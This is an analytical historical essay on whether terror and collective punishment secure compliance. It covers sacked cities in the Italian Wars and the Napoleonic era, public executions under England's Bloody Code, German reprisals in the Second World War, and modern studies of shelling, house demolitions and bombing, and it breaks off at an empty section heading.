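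The French campaigns in Italy are hard to interpret for this reason. In 1494 French troops massacred people at Mordano, and the local ruler, Caterina Sforza, then sided with the French. The French diplomat Philippe de Commynes attributed her decision to the bombardment as well as the sack. Bowd quotes an observer who wrote that the cruelty had made people of every rank hate the French. In 1499, after French troops sacked Rocca d'Arazzo and Annona, several cities including Milan surrendered quickly. But Milan's defences were already weak. Badly paid garrisons had rebelled, and the commander at Rocca d'Arazzo had reportedly taken a bribe of 800 ducats.

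The evidence that terror worked is stronger for Naples. In 1501 the French took Capua and killed between 2,000 and 5,000 people, by contemporary estimates. Their commander reportedly led an envoy from Naples past the bodies and told him that Naples would suffer worse if it waited for the artillery. Many Neapolitans fled in panic, and their king ordered the city to surrender and pay a large ransom. But the threat would have meant little if the French had not had the guns to carry it out.

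Historians of the Mongols are more confident. Giessauf quotes David Morgan's judgement that "there can be no disputing that it worked". He also cites Stephen Turnbull, who observed that Genghis Khan captured cities much more easily in Muslim Central Asia than in China. Turnbull attributes this to the Chinese having lived beside nomads for centuries, whereas the Mongols were terrifying strangers to Central Asians. The comparison is not good evidence that terror worked, because the two regions also differed in their defences and politics.

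Terror probably hastened surrender where people already expected to lose and believed the promise of mercy. There is much less reason to think it could work for an army that was unable to take the city by force.

### Soldiers' anger and greed

Bowd argues that massacres in the Italian Wars involved a good deal of calculation, which contemporaries obscured by usually blaming them on "fury". Princes and generals often ordered or approved the killing. When Charles VIII of France took Monte San Giovanni in 1495, he wanted revenge because the defenders had mutilated his heralds. He also wrote that their punishment would be an example to others, and described the assault as the most beautiful pleasure in the world.

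Commanders could, however, make use of massacres they had not planned. At Capua, the killing interfered with the policy. The citizens were negotiating and had offered 60,000 ducats when French infantry climbed through the breaches shouting "Sack!" Their captains could not hold them back. The men killed people who were trying to surrender, and the commander later used the massacre to frighten Naples. At Ravenna in 1512, Gascon soldiers in the French army also broke in while the city was arranging its surrender. Later that year Spanish troops sacked Prato, and Cardinal Giovanni de' Medici wrote that the cruelty had displeased him but would at least terrify others.

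Soldiers and their commanders wanted different things from a siege. A surrender saved the commander time and men, and might bring him a large payment from the city. Ordinary soldiers often saw little of that money, so they did better from a sack. At Mirandola in 1511, Pope Julius II gave in to his infantry, who preferred plunder to a fine paid to their commander. Rulers made the problem worse by failing to pay or feed their armies. The troops who attacked Ravenna and Prato were desperate for food.

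Commanders could also exploit their men's reputation. Gaspare da Sanseverino, an Italian officer with the French, warned the defenders of Mordano that the French were like rabid dogs and that nobody could restrain them. This warning made the threat of a massacre easier to believe, but it also gave the defenders reason to doubt that he could protect them if they surrendered.

The Mongols seem to have had more control over their troops. Their law forbade soldiers, on pain of death, to plunder before the general gave permission. Thomas of Spalato, a churchman who lived in Dalmatia during the invasion, describes Mongols beheading a crowd of captives and leaving the clothes on the bodies to show that they had not killed for loot. This discipline fits a deliberate policy of terror much better than the events at Capua do.

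The British sack of Badajoz fits the coercive explanation worst. In April 1812 the Duke of Wellington's army stormed the French-held Spanish town, suffering 3,713 casualties in the assault. The soldiers spared the French garrison but spent about three days robbing, raping and killing Spanish civilians, whom they had come to liberate. In *Storm and Sack*, Daly quotes an officer who wrote that the soldiers were furious about their labours and their lost companions. Daly also lists drunkenness and hostility to the Spanish among the causes, and finds that a minority of the troops committed the atrocities.

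In the Lieber Institute's *The Sack of Cities* (2026), Daly estimates that the sack of Badajoz killed around 125 civilians, though writers have compared it to the worst massacres of the Thirty Years' War. The sack made no sense as a lesson to other garrisons, because it punished townspeople for a decision they had not made. The French had held out because Napoleon had ordered his garrisons in 1810 not to surrender when the enemy breached the walls. The French garrison at San Sebastián also refused to surrender the next year, and British troops again spared the soldiers and sacked the town.

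### How armies gave up the right of sack

By 1812 the sack of a besieged town had been rare in Western Europe for about a century. During the War of the Spanish Succession (1701–1714), the Duke of Marlborough conducted 26 sieges in the Low Countries, all of which ended in a negotiated surrender without the town being stormed or sacked.

Daly explains the change partly by better artillery, which made it harder to defend a breach. Officers also came to agree that a garrison had done its duty once the besiegers breached the walls, if not earlier. Both changes meant that armies had less to gain from terror. Suppose 90% of towns already surrender, and an army loses 5 units by storming one that resists. Even a massacre that made every later town surrender would then save an average of only 0.5 units per town. If the massacre itself set the army back 12 units, the army would need more than 24 towns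 ahead of it to come out ahead. The old right of sack still stood, though, so fear of it may have encouraged some of these surrenders.

States also began to pay and supply their armies more regularly, so soldiers had less need to plunder. Military writers increasingly described humane treatment of civilians as part of an officer's honour. When French troops sacked Bergen-op-Zoom in 1747 and killed an estimated 2,000 civilians, even soldiers who were there expressed horror. King Louis XV nevertheless promoted their commander to marshal.

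European armies did not show all enemies the same restraint. Russian troops massacred much of the Ottoman garrison at Ochakov in 1737 even though it had raised a white flag, and the British sacked Seringapatam in India in 1799. Eighteenth-century writers on the laws of war generally applied their rules only to enemies they considered "civilised".

Wellington issued orders against plunder after his troops first sacked a town in Spain, and he sent military police into captured towns. One of his generals, Sir Thomas Graham, thought only a different military code would keep men in order after they stormed a town. The Lieber Institute traces that code to the American Civil War, when the Union's Lieber Code of 1863 made sacking a town punishable by death, even after an assault. The Hague Convention of 1899 then prohibited the pillage of any town or place, "even when taken by assault".

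## Public execution as a deterrent

A court that hangs a thief in public is using exemplary punishment, as Cleon wanted Athens to do at Mytilene. British courts hanged criminals in front of crowds until 1868, 55 years after British troops sacked San Sebastián. Punishment was less certain for a thief than for a rebellious city, because most thieves in early modern Europe got away, while a city cannot hide from the army outside its walls.

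States had few people to catch criminals. Bindler and Hjalmarsson (2021), in *The Impact of the First Professional Police Forces on Crime*, describe policing in London before 1829. Each parish had its own night watchmen, and the Bow Street Runners, who tracked down serious offenders, began around 1750 with eight men. Constables supplemented their low pay with rewards for catching criminals, but received none for preventing crimes.

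### Why a weak state punishes harshly

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, assumed that people commit a crime when they expect to do better by it than by using their time and money in other ways. Let g be the gain from the crime, p the chance of punishment, and f the severity of the punishment in the same units as the gain. For someone who cares only about the average result, the threat deters the crime when:

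g < pf

This is the compliance condition for a person who has nothing to fear from the courts while obeying the law.

Suppose a theft is worth 10 to the thief and carries a 2% chance of punishment. If the punishment has a severity of 400, the thief's expected loss is 8, so he still gains by stealing. A severity of 600 raises the expected loss to 12 and deters him. But if the harsher penalty makes juries reluctant to convict, and the chance of punishment falls to 1.5%, the expected loss drops to 9 and he gains by stealing again.

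Raising the chance of conviction means paying for more constables, judges and juries, while harsher sentences for the few people already on trial may cost very little. Becker thought this helped explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries combined severe penalties with a low chance of conviction. Taken to its limit, this reasoning implies that a state should catch only a tiny number of offenders and punish them extremely harshly.

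Becker saw that juries might refuse to go along with this. He also pointed out that the result depends on how offenders feel about risk. Doubling the chance of punishment deters people who enjoy risk more than doubling its severity does, while the opposite is true for people who dislike risk.

### The wheel, the gibbet and the Bloody Code

In France and many German states, executioners broke some criminals on the wheel, smashing their limbs with an iron bar or a heavy wheel and leaving them on display, sometimes while they were still alive. English courts mostly used hanging, and could also order the corpse gibbeted, or hung in chains in a public place. *Rethinking the Bloody Code in Eighteenth-Century Britain* (King and Ward, 2014) counts 134 murderers gibbeted in England and Wales between 1752 and 1834, when Parliament abolished the practice.

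Parliament meanwhile extended the death penalty to more and more crimes, most of them against property, through laws later known as the Bloody Code. Walliss, in *New directions in the historiography of the administration of the Bloody Code*, puts the number of capital crimes at 50 in 1688 and more than 220 by 1820. Hangings did not increase with the number of statutes. King and Ward cite estimates of 25 to 30 hangings a year per 100,000 people around 1600, and only 1.3 by 1750.

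Most people condemned to death under the Bloody Code were not executed. Gatrell (1994) estimates in *The Hanging Tree* that courts in England and Wales sentenced 35,000 people to death between 1770 and 1830, and that about 7,000 of them were hanged. The authorities sent most of the others to Australia or to prison ships.

Between 1760 and the early 1780s, the number of people hanged in London rose even as the share of condemned people who were hanged fell. Devereaux (2013), in *England's "Bloody Code" in Crisis and Transition*, counted hangings of people condemned at the Old Bailey, London's main criminal court, excluding murderers. In 1760 six people were hanged, 67% of those condemned. In one year of the early 1780s, 60 were hanged, 36% of those condemned. The number reached 93 in 1785, and on one morning that February the hangmen at Newgate Prison executed 20 people at once.

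British ministers did not think public hangings were working. In 1785 the Solicitor General told the House of Commons that the large numbers of people hanged every few months showed the laws to be "inadequate to the end". But the hangings were partly a response to rising crime. The armed forces had discharged many men after the American war, harvests were poor, and the war had stopped Britain from transporting convicts to America. Crime might have risen further without the hangings, so its persistence does not show that they deterred nobody.

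### Pardons and reluctant juries

The historian Douglas Hay argued in 1975 that condemning five people for every one who was hanged suited the ruling class very well, although it looks like a careless way to deter crime. A condemned man's best hope was often a word from a landowner or employer, so fear of the gallows gave the poor a reason to defer to powerful people. In the debate that followed, which Walliss describes, Peter King objected that many of the people who decided a prisoner's fate did not belong to the elite, and that youth and previous good conduct influenced pardons. Hay replied that even in King's evidence, support from the higher classes was crucial to a petition's success.

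King and Ward's figures cast doubt on the idea that hanging was essential to class rule everywhere. Between 1751 and 1775, London hanged 3.85 property offenders a year per 100,000 people, more than fifty times the average for the ten counties with the lowest rates. Anglesey, Glamorgan and Merioneth hanged none, and landowners there evidently maintained their authority without such hangings.

People in these places often refused to co-operate with hangings. A juror at Caernarvon said that he and his fellow jurors had acquitted a man they knew to be guilty because they thought death too severe a penalty. In 1769 the sheriff of Flintshire had to look for an executioner in Liverpool and Shrewsbury because no Welshman would hang a local burglar. Petitioners won a reprieve for another burglar, whom a judge had left to hang at Cardiff in 1813, after warning that the execution would discourage humane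 victims from prosecuting and so lead to more burglaries.

Victims' reluctance to prosecute makes it hard to tell whether an execution deterred anyone. In 1789 George Hardinge, a judge in Wales, complained about lenience towards sheep stealers and left two of them to hang, the first to be hanged on his circuit for decades. Two years later he pointed out that nobody had been charged with sheep stealing since, and took this as proof of deterrence. King and Ward think it more likely that victims who found hanging repugnant had stopped prosecuting than that the hill farmers had suddenly stopped stealing one another's sheep.

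London juries had similar scruples. Bindler and Hjalmarsson (2018), in *How Punishment Severity Affects Jury Verdicts*, studied Old Bailey trials from 1772 to 1871. Parliament abolished the death penalty for one offence after another during this period, so they could compare verdicts for offences that had ceased to be capital with those for other offences. Abolition raised the chance of conviction by 22 percentage points, according to the American Economic Association's *Fitting the punishment to the crime* (2018), and the increase lasted.

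If juries had previously convicted half of all defendants, a rise of that size would make punishment 44% more likely for anyone who came to trial. Under Becker's condition, the state could then cut the punishment's severity by almost a third without weakening the deterrent. Most people would consider the difference between hanging and prison larger than that, so the effect on juries alone was probably not enough to make the milder law the better deterrent.

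### The robber and the witness

A penalty that deters robbery may also encourage robbers to kill. The Italian jurist Cesare Beccaria warned in *On Crimes and Punishments* (1764) that savage penalties drive people to commit further crimes to escape punishment for the first. The economist George Stigler returned to the problem in an essay reprinted as *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1974). Economists call the solution marginal deterrence, which means punishing each crime more severely than any lesser one.

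Suppose a robber has a 10% chance of hanging if his victim lives to identify him and a 4% chance if he kills her. If hanging has a severity of 600, his expected punishment is 60 if he leaves her alive and 24 if he kills her. The law therefore gives him a reason to commit murder. To remove it, the state would have to make the punishment for murder two and a half times as severe as hanging, or reduce the severity of the punishment for robbery below 240. The robber may be unwilling to kill, and the authorities may search harder for a murderer, but the law should not have to depend on either.

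Parliament tried to punish murder more severely than other capital crimes. The Murder Act of 1752 required the authorities to give hanged murderers' bodies to surgeons for dissection or hang them in chains, and many people dreaded both. In 1786 the government sponsored a bill to extend dissection to other capital convicts, hoping that more frightening executions would allow it to carry out fewer. The bill, which would have reduced the difference between the punishments for robbery and murder, failed.

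Pardons did more to preserve that difference. Courts nearly always hanged convicted murderers, but robbers were increasingly likely to escape the gallows. The authorities hanged 46% of the robbers condemned at the Old Bailey in the 1780s, but just over 12% during the first decade in office of Lord Eldon, who became Lord Chancellor in 1801. Eldon later said that he had distinguished between robbers who used personal violence and those who did not. A robber who knew about this policy had good reason not to hurt anyone.

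### What the crowd saw

Governments also had reasons for public executions that Becker's condition leaves out. The French philosopher Michel Foucault opened *Discipline and Punish* (1975) with the death of Robert-François Damiens, who had stabbed Louis XV in 1757. Executioners tore his flesh with pincers and used horses to pull him apart. Foucault argued that every crime was also an attack on the king, and that the execution restored the king's power by showing how far it exceeded the criminal's. If so, a private punishment would not have restored that power, even if it deterred crime equally well.

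The Dutch historian Pieter Spierenburg, in *The Spectacle of Suffering* (1984), thought that rulers needed public executions while their hold on power was insecure, and could do without them as states became more stable. The upper classes also came to dislike the sight of physical suffering. Gatrell doubted that growing sympathy had much effect in England, where, in his view, the system of capital punishment collapsed suddenly in the 1830s. Devereaux thinks officials responded to public feeling well before then. Hangings at the Old Bailey had already fallen to three in 1808, though the resumption of transportation in 1787 had also made them easier to avoid. After hangings rose again in 1820 and 1821, Eldon advised the Home Secretary, Robert Peel, that the time for executing so many people at once had passed.

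Spectators could get used to executions. Beccaria argued that people's minds harden as punishments become crueller, so that after a hundred years of cruelty the wheel frightens them no more than prison once did. In Becker's terms, repeated executions reduce the perceived severity of punishment (f), and the state has to inflict more pain to get the same effect. In 1783 the government instead tried to make each hanging more shocking by replacing the long procession from Newgate to the gallows at Tyburn with a shorter, more carefully staged ceremony outside the prison.

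Spectators could also side with the prisoner. Queen Mary's government burned about 280 Protestants in England between 1555 and 1558. After the first burning, the Spanish ambassador, Simon Renard, reported that onlookers had wept and gathered up the ashes and bones. He feared a revolt and suggested secret executions, banishment or imprisonment instead. A martyr who expects a reward in heaven may be impossible to deter, and can convince others that the cause is worth dying for by accepting a terrible death. In mid-eighteenth-century Cornwall, a judge gave up his plan to gibbet an offender after hearing that the man's friends would cut the body down and give the mob a "new triumph".

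### Certainty and severity

Beccaria thought that a mild punishment people were certain to receive would deter better than a terrible one they might escape. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham agreed that certainty mattered, but added the rule that a punishment should be more severe when it is less certain. Becker showed that this rule holds if the state cannot change the chance of punishment. If the state can choose both the chance and the severity, it will often do best to raise or lower them together, for instance by pursuing murderers harder than petty thieves and punishing them more severely.

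The British government had tried to follow Beccaria's advice in 1785, when the Solicitor General introduced a bill for a London police force that was meant to make detection certain and a moderate punishment unavoidable. Parliament and the local authorities rejected it. Peel created the Metropolitan Police in 1829, and the force had more than 3,000 officers by May 1830. He sharply reduced hangings at the Old Bailey in 1830, the first full year of police patrols.

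Bindler and Hjalmarsson compared crime in the parts of London that the new police patrolled with crime elsewhere in the city. Robbery trials fell by more than 40%, but trials for burglary and homicide did not change consistently. Burglary may still have fallen, because the police may also have caught more burglars, which would have kept the number of trials up. Records from London's police offices fit this explanation, since reports of property crime fell while charges rose.

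Modern research supports the same conclusion. In *Deterrence*, Nagin (2013) found consistent evidence that changes in police presence deter crime, but that lengthening already long prison sentences has at most a modest effect. In a later essay with the same title, Nagin argued that the certainty of arrest deters people, rather than the certainty of the punishment that follows. Tyler (2024), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, ranks the likelihood of punishment as the strongest deterrent, followed by its speed and then its severity.

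The evidence on the death penalty is much weaker. The National Research Council's *Deterrence and the Death Penalty* (2012) reviewed American studies from after 1976. Some concluded that executions save many lives, others that they increase homicides, and others that they make no difference. The committee, which Nagin chaired, concluded that none of these studies could show whether the death penalty affects homicide. According to the Death Penalty Information Center's *National Research Council Concludes Deterrence Studies Should Not Influence Death Penalty*, the studies did not account for the effect of other punishments for murder and relied on implausible assumptions about how potential murderers perceive the risk of execution.

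These findings apply only partly to the eighteenth century. Adding five years to a twenty-year sentence is a small change compared with replacing transportation with hanging, so severity may have mattered more then than it does now. Public executions may also have changed how likely people thought they were to be punished. *Arrested Development*, a paper on modern offenders, reports that several studies found no relationship between the actual risk of punishment and the risk people perceive. A Londoner who had just watched twenty people hang might have overestimated the risk, at least for a while.

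Researchers cannot survey the people who watched public hangings, and they have no reliable counts of crime from before the police existed. Hangings also tended to increase when crime did, which makes any deterrent effect hard to detect. The evidence on the certainty of punishment is better, because researchers can compare the periods before and after the law changed and the police arrived. It supports Beccaria's view that a state could rely less on terror once it could catch and convict more offenders.

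## Reprisals and collective punishment

An army occupying a hostile country may have even less chance of catching offenders than the parish watchmen of eighteenth-century London had. Someone who shoots a soldier at night can disappear among people who speak his language and may hide him. If the army cannot find him, its commanders may punish his neighbours, who are easy to find. Commanders who do this hope that the neighbours will inform on the next attacker or restrain him, or that he will hold back for their sake.

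Collective punishment means punishing a group for what one of its members did or may have done. It can influence an attacker only if he cares about the people who will suffer. His neighbours can be pressured into helping the army only if they are able to help and believe that doing so will keep them safe.

### German reprisals in occupied Europe

On 16 September 1941 Field Marshal Wilhelm Keitel signed *Communist Insurrection in occupied territories* (1941), a Supreme Command of the Armed Forces order to German commanders across occupied Europe. He told them to treat every act of resistance as Communist and to regard the deaths of 50 to 100 Communists as suitable atonement for the death of one German soldier. Keitel reasoned that human life often counted for nothing in unsettled countries, so only unusual severity would deter resistance. He also ruled out starting with lenient penalties and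 threatening harsher ones.

Keitel used severity to make up for the low chance of catching the attackers, much as the British Parliament had done with the Bloody Code. Unlike the victims of German reprisals, the people hanged under the Code had been convicted of a crime.

In Serbia, General Franz Boehme applied the upper figure. On 4 October 1941, after the deaths of 21 German soldiers, he ordered the execution of 2,100 people from the concentration camps at Sabac and Belgrade, according to the prosecution's case in the Nuremberg Trials Project archive. Most of them were Jews and Communists. Camp prisoners could not inform on the attackers or restrain them, so killing prisoners could deter only attackers who felt responsible for them. The choice of victims also suggests another motive, because the Nazis were persecuting Jews and Communists anyway. At the end of the month, Boehme reported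 that his forces had shot 2,300 hostages at Kragujevac and 1,700 at Kraljevo.

German units kept count of how many people they still had to shoot. The indictment in the Legal Tools Database gives the rates as 100 executions for each German killed and 50 for each one wounded. Thompson (2004), in *Anti-partisan warfare and reprisals in WWII Yugoslavia*, reproduces a report in which the 342nd Infantry Division calculated a quota of 4,850 executions by the end of October. The division had shot 1,600 people and asked for instructions about the other 3,250 because it had run out of prisoners.

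Villagers could do little to avoid reprisals. The evidence in the Nuremberg Trials Project includes a complaint from a judge whose brothers were among five men shot beside a stable. He wrote that nobody in their village had joined the Communists and that the inhabitants had followed every German order exactly, yet people now assumed his brothers had been Communists.

In Italy the Germans usually killed ten people in reprisal for each German killed. After a bomb attack on a police regiment in Rome in March 1944, they killed 335 men in the Ardeatine Caves. Spindler's *Repression from Two Sides* describes how the occupiers and their Italian allies displayed bodies in public and threatened anyone who tried to bury them. Spindler concludes that the reprisals failed to crush the resistance and drove more young people into it.

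However, a rise in the number of resistance groups can be misleading evidence of a backlash. *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?* (Lyall 2009) gives the example of Liakhovo, a Russian village that German tanks razed after partisans destroyed a convoy. The number of partisan bands in the surrounding region then rose from 39 to 74, but the historian Alexander Hill found that the partisans had split their existing bands because it had become too dangerous to gather in large groups. He concluded that German repression held down partisan violence in the region until autumn 1943, when people could see that the war was turning against Germany.

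### The ban on reprisals

Field Marshal Wilhelm List, a senior German commander in the Balkans, said at his trial that he had never set a ratio for killing hostages. The tribunal accepted this in its judgment (Nuremberg Trials Project) but found that he had Keitel's order distributed.

The Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949 then banned the practice. Article 33 forbids collective penalties, as well as reprisals against protected persons or their property. Protected persons are mainly civilians in the hands of an enemy or occupying power. Article 34 forbids taking hostages. A 1977 protocol extended the ban on reprisals to the civilian population, cultural objects, the environment and the infrastructure that people need to survive (Rymarczyk, 2025).

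### When obedience protects nobody

Selective violence targets people for what they did, while indiscriminate violence hits them regardless. In *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2006), the political scientist Stathis Kalyvas argued that indiscriminate violence is usually counterproductive because obeying does not protect anyone from it. In the compliance condition, this is the case where p equals q. The judge's brothers, for example, would have been no worse off if they had helped the partisans.

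People may even be safer with the rebels. Kalyvas and Matthew Kocher, whom Lyall quotes, suggested that people may join a rebellion "not in spite of the risk but in order to better manage it." Suppose a man has a 10% chance of dying in a reprisal if he stays at home and a 12% chance of dying if he joins the partisans. If the army doubles the number of villagers it shoots, the risk at home rises to 20% and joining becomes the safer choice. Rebels can exploit this by attacking near villages that do not support them and leaving the army to punish the inhabitants.

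Kalyvas's review cites at least a hundred studies and 45 historical cases in which collective targeting led to more rebel violence. Lyall objects that much of the evidence in this field comes from victims who became rebels. Researchers seldom hear from people who thought about joining but were too frightened.

### Submission and defiance

*One-Sided Violence in Two-Sided Wars* (Zhukov 2026) models an army and a rebel group competing for the help of civilians, who can divide their co-operation between the two. The model uses two variables that range from 0 to 1: λ is the selectivity of the army's violence, and θ is a civilian's exposure to stray harm. Someone who lives beside a bridge that the army often shells has a high θ. Someone whose job or friends make them look like a collaborator has a low θ, because they have more to fear from an army that targets individuals.

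Suppose the army adds one unit of violence while the rebels hold back. Zhukov's assumptions give two costs:

Cost of helping the rebels = λ(1 − θ)

Cost of helping the army = θ(1 − λ)

Subtracting the second from the first gives λ − θ. The civilian therefore moves toward the army when the selectivity of the army's violence exceeds the civilian's exposure to stray harm, and toward the rebels when it does not. Zhukov calls these responses submission and defiance.

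Suppose a farmer has a θ of 0.4. If the army has good informants and a λ of 0.7, he loses 0.42 by helping the rebels and 0.12 by helping the army, so he submits. If the army shells the area knowing little about who lives there, and λ is 0.2, he loses 0.12 by helping the rebels and 0.32 by helping the army. He now has a reason to help the rebels, and further shelling strengthens it.

The second result depends on a debatable assumption. Zhukov says stray harm falls on civilians regardless of their allegiances, but in his equations it counts only against helping the army. If shells were equally likely to kill the farmer whichever side he helped, stray harm would make no difference to his choice, and the small chance that the army would hunt him down would still give him a reason to submit. Defiance makes sense if the rebels can warn or shelter their supporters, as Kalyvas and Kocher's argument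 implies. Anger, which the model leaves out, could also lead him to defy the army.

Zhukov tested the model on 136 samples of conflict data from 50 countries. Because he could not observe whom civilians were helping, he measured how persistently the government side used violence while its opponents held back, compared with the reverse. He measured selectivity as the share of government violence directed at armed opponents rather than civilians. In 74% of the samples, the government side was relatively more persistent where its violence was more selective, and the difference was statistically significant in 39%. No sample showed a significant difference in the other direction. These results fit the model, but Zhukov acknowledges that better-trained units may be both more selective and more persistent, in which case civilians need not have responded as he predicts.

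### Armies that can afford a backlash

An army may go on using indiscriminate violence even if this drives civilians to the other side. Suppose shelling loses an army 2 units' worth of civilian co-operation and uses ammunition worth 1 unit. An army that depends on local people for food, labour and information ends up 3 units worse off. An army with supplies and recruits from elsewhere has the same losses but may gain 4 units by wearing down the rebels' support, even if it hits their supporters only by chance, which would leave it 1 unit ahead.

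In 16 of his 136 samples, Zhukov found that the government side was significantly more persistent than its opponents even where its violence was mostly indiscriminate. In Liberia's first civil war, for example, Charles Taylor's forces lived off timber and minerals and so had little need for civilian co-operation.

German-occupied Belarus allows a closer test, because partisans there sometimes cut off the occupiers' outside supplies. The Germans burned more than 8,500 villages there between 1941 and 1944. In *External Resources and Indiscriminate Violence*, Zhukov (2016) estimates that German killings of civilians rose by 136% in the month after partisans attacked a garrison and fell by 45% in the month after partisans derailed a train.

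Partisans might have chosen to derail trains where the Germans were less violent anyway. To reduce this bias, Zhukov studied August 1943, when partisans derailed 1,286 trains on orders from Moscow that took no account of the danger to civilians. He matched villages near the derailments with similar villages near intact railway lines. Over the next three months, German violence fell more sharply in the villages near the derailments, by about seven deaths and 28 burned houses per village.

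Zhukov's explanation is that the Germans needed local people to repair the tracks. After partisans destroyed the railway station at Slavnoe in August 1942, the high command ordered the army to burn every village nearby. General Johann-Georg Richert later said he had objected because "we needed that population to clear the railroad tracks." The high command agreed to spare the villages, but soldiers still shot 100 people, including some who had nothing to do with the attack. Richert gave this account at his own war crimes trial, so he had reason to make himself look restrained.

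The occupiers also killed for reasons other than partisan attacks. After Zhukov accounted for partisan activity, districts where Jews had made up 30% of the population before the war had about 26 more killings a month than districts with almost no Jews. He explains when the Germans carried out reprisals, not whether they worked. At their peak, the partisans had nearly 122,000 armed members and controlled 58% of occupied Belarus, but nobody knows how many there would have been without the reprisals.

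### Shelling in Chechnya

Lyall's study of Chechnya, where Russia was fighting a separatist insurgency, is among the strongest evidence that indiscriminate violence can reduce rebel attacks. He examined 159 Russian artillery strikes on populated places between 2000 and 2005. The strikes killed at least 265 people.

These strikes are useful to researchers because they were close to random. One Russian base fired 71% of them, at irregular times, under a doctrine meant to make it dangerous for rebels to move around. Accidents and drunken soldiers caused most of the fire from the other base. Lyall paired each shelled village with a similar unshelled one and counted rebel attacks in the 90 days before and after the strike.

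The average number of attacks fell from 2.11 to 1.50 in the shelled villages and from 2.15 to 2.05 in the others. Lyall attributes the difference, a 24% reduction, to the shelling. He found no sign that the rebels had moved their attacks to settlements within about five kilometres.

Lyall suggests that villagers may have blamed the rebels for drawing fire and pressed them to stop. But if the shelling was random, a village that drove out its rebels was no safer than before. Either the villagers misunderstood why the Russians were shelling them, or the shelling worked as brute force, by making it harder for rebels to move and supply themselves.

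Emil Souleimanov and David Siroky, in *Random or Retributive?* (2016), argue that this kind of study misses the rebels' response because the response comes later and sometimes in another place. They used ethnographic evidence from Chechen villages in the same war. When Russian forces retaliated against a village, people from that village waited at least nine months and then attacked in other areas, to avoid bringing more retaliation on their families and neighbours. After random violence, they waited at least six months and attacked in the same area, because they did not expect retaliation there.

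Lyall looked for delayed responses by measuring the time between a strike and the first rebel attack that followed. The risk of a first attack was highest in the first two weeks and then declined. However, this test would miss someone who took revenge nine months later in a village where other rebels had already attacked. Souleimanov and Siroky's evidence comes from the stories of people who took revenge, so it cannot show how many others the Russians frightened out of fighting.

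Fear of retaliation led the avengers to attack away from home. This protected Russian soldiers near the punished village but put soldiers elsewhere at greater risk.

### House demolitions in the West Bank and Gaza

A government cannot punish a suicide bomber after a successful attack, but it can punish his family. During the second Palestinian uprising, which began in 2000, the Israeli army demolished the homes of suicide bombers and of other Palestinians it linked to attacks. These punitive demolitions were selective in that the army chose each house because of what a particular person had done or was suspected of doing. They were also collective punishment, because relatives who may have done nothing lost their homes. Human rights organizations challenged the policy as a war crime, while Israeli officials argued that it fell within the Fourth Geneva Convention's exception for military necessity.

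The army also carried out what researchers call precautionary demolitions, clearing houses because of their location, such as those along the border between Gaza and Egypt. In *Counter-Suicide-Terrorism*, Benmelech, Berrebi and Klor (2015) compared the effects of both kinds of demolition. They counted the suicide attackers from each district each month and compared changes within districts, adjusting for yearly changes that affected all districts.

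When the number of punitive demolitions in a district rose by about two in a month, the number of suicide attackers from that district fell by 11.7% the following month. The effect then faded and did not extend to other districts. A rise of about eight precautionary demolitions increased the number of attackers by 48.7%.

The estimate for precautionary demolitions is less secure. It covers only 2004 and 2005, when there were 28 suicide attackers in all. It is statistically significant only at the district level, and only without Rafah, where the army demolished 619 houses in nine months of 2004. The study lacked comparable data on where other kinds of attackers came from, so some people may have switched to attacks it did not count.

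According to Foreign Policy In Focus, the Israeli army stopped punitive demolitions in 2005 after its own studies found that they did not achieve their purpose. This could be consistent with Benmelech and colleagues' findings, since a policy that deters attackers for only a month may well look like a failure over several years.

*When Deterrence Backfires* (Freedman and Klor, 2022) uses 25 polls to examine how the demolitions affected Palestinian opinion. According to a summary in Peace Science Digest, *How Indiscriminate Counterterrorism Can Backfire*, opinion did not shift after punitive demolitions. After precautionary ones, people in the same district became less likely to support negotiations or Fatah, the more moderate of the main Palestinian parties, and the change was still present twelve weeks later. Where opinion hardened, people from the district killed more Israelis between 90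 and 180 days after the poll. Lyall's 90-day window would have ended before this increase began.

### Bombing in South Vietnam

Two studies found that American bombing strengthened the Viet Cong, the Communist insurgents in South Vietnam. One of them, *Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War* (Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas, 2011), used the American military's ratings of who controlled each hamlet in 1969 and found that bombing shifted control toward the Viet Cong. However, the Americans may have bombed hamlets that the government was already losing.

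*Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (Dell and Querubín, 2018) found that bombing hamlets in the Vietnam War increased Viet Cong activity and weakened local government and civic organizations. An American computer system combined survey answers about each hamlet into a security score, then rounded the score to a letter grade that influenced where aircraft bombed. The paper compared hamlets just on either side of a rounding threshold, which could be almost identical even though the one with the worse grade was more likely to be bombed.

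### Why the results differ

Studies that follow events for different lengths of time can reach opposite conclusions about the same violence. Suppose rebels attack near a village twice a quarter. Shelling reduces this to 1.5 attacks in the next quarter, but people's anger then raises it to 2.2 in each of the following three. A researcher who stops after the first quarter will record a 25% fall, although the total for the year has risen from 8 to 8.1.

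A similar problem arises if reprisals push violence farther away. Lyall checked the settlements near each shelled village, so he would have missed people who sought revenge in another part of Chechnya. A local commander would miss them too, and could honestly report that his reprisals had worked.

Selectivity explains much of the contrast between the two kinds of demolition. A man considering a suicide attack could protect his family's house from punitive demolition by not attacking, but he could do nothing to save one that stood in the way of a buffer zone. The bombing of Vietnamese hamlets resembles the buffer-zone demolitions in this respect. The Chechen results fit this explanation less well, unless the shelling worked by brute force.

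Indiscriminate violence can deprive rebels of civilian support if there is enough of it. Lyall describes the Vietnamese province of Dinh Tuong, where massive shelling drove people into government camps and left the Viet Cong without their support. An insurgent there said that people hated the Americans but were also frightened, and that the safe areas shrank "like a piece of meat drying in the sun." The Americans did not need to persuade these villagers to inform on anyone, because the rebels could no longer live among them.

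Control of territory affects how selective an army can be. Benmelech and colleagues point out that the Israeli army needed accurate intelligence to identify the right house to demolish, and enough control to enter the Palestinian city where it stood. An army that holds a village day and night can protect people who inform on the rebels. If it can only shell or bomb the village, it can't protect informants, so it learns little and hits the wrong people. Reprisals are therefore least likely to win co-operation where armies are most tempted to use them.

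Soviet forces fighting nationalist insurgents in western Ukraine from 1944 to 1950 had the advantage of a local government. Zhukov found that their one-sided violence was more persistent where it was more selective, but also that they persisted where over 93% of it fell on civilians. Of the local conditions he examined, the number of village councils made the most difference. He treats the councils mainly as a link to outside supplies and personnel, though they could also have helped the police identify whom to arrest.

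## Hostages as security and as leverage

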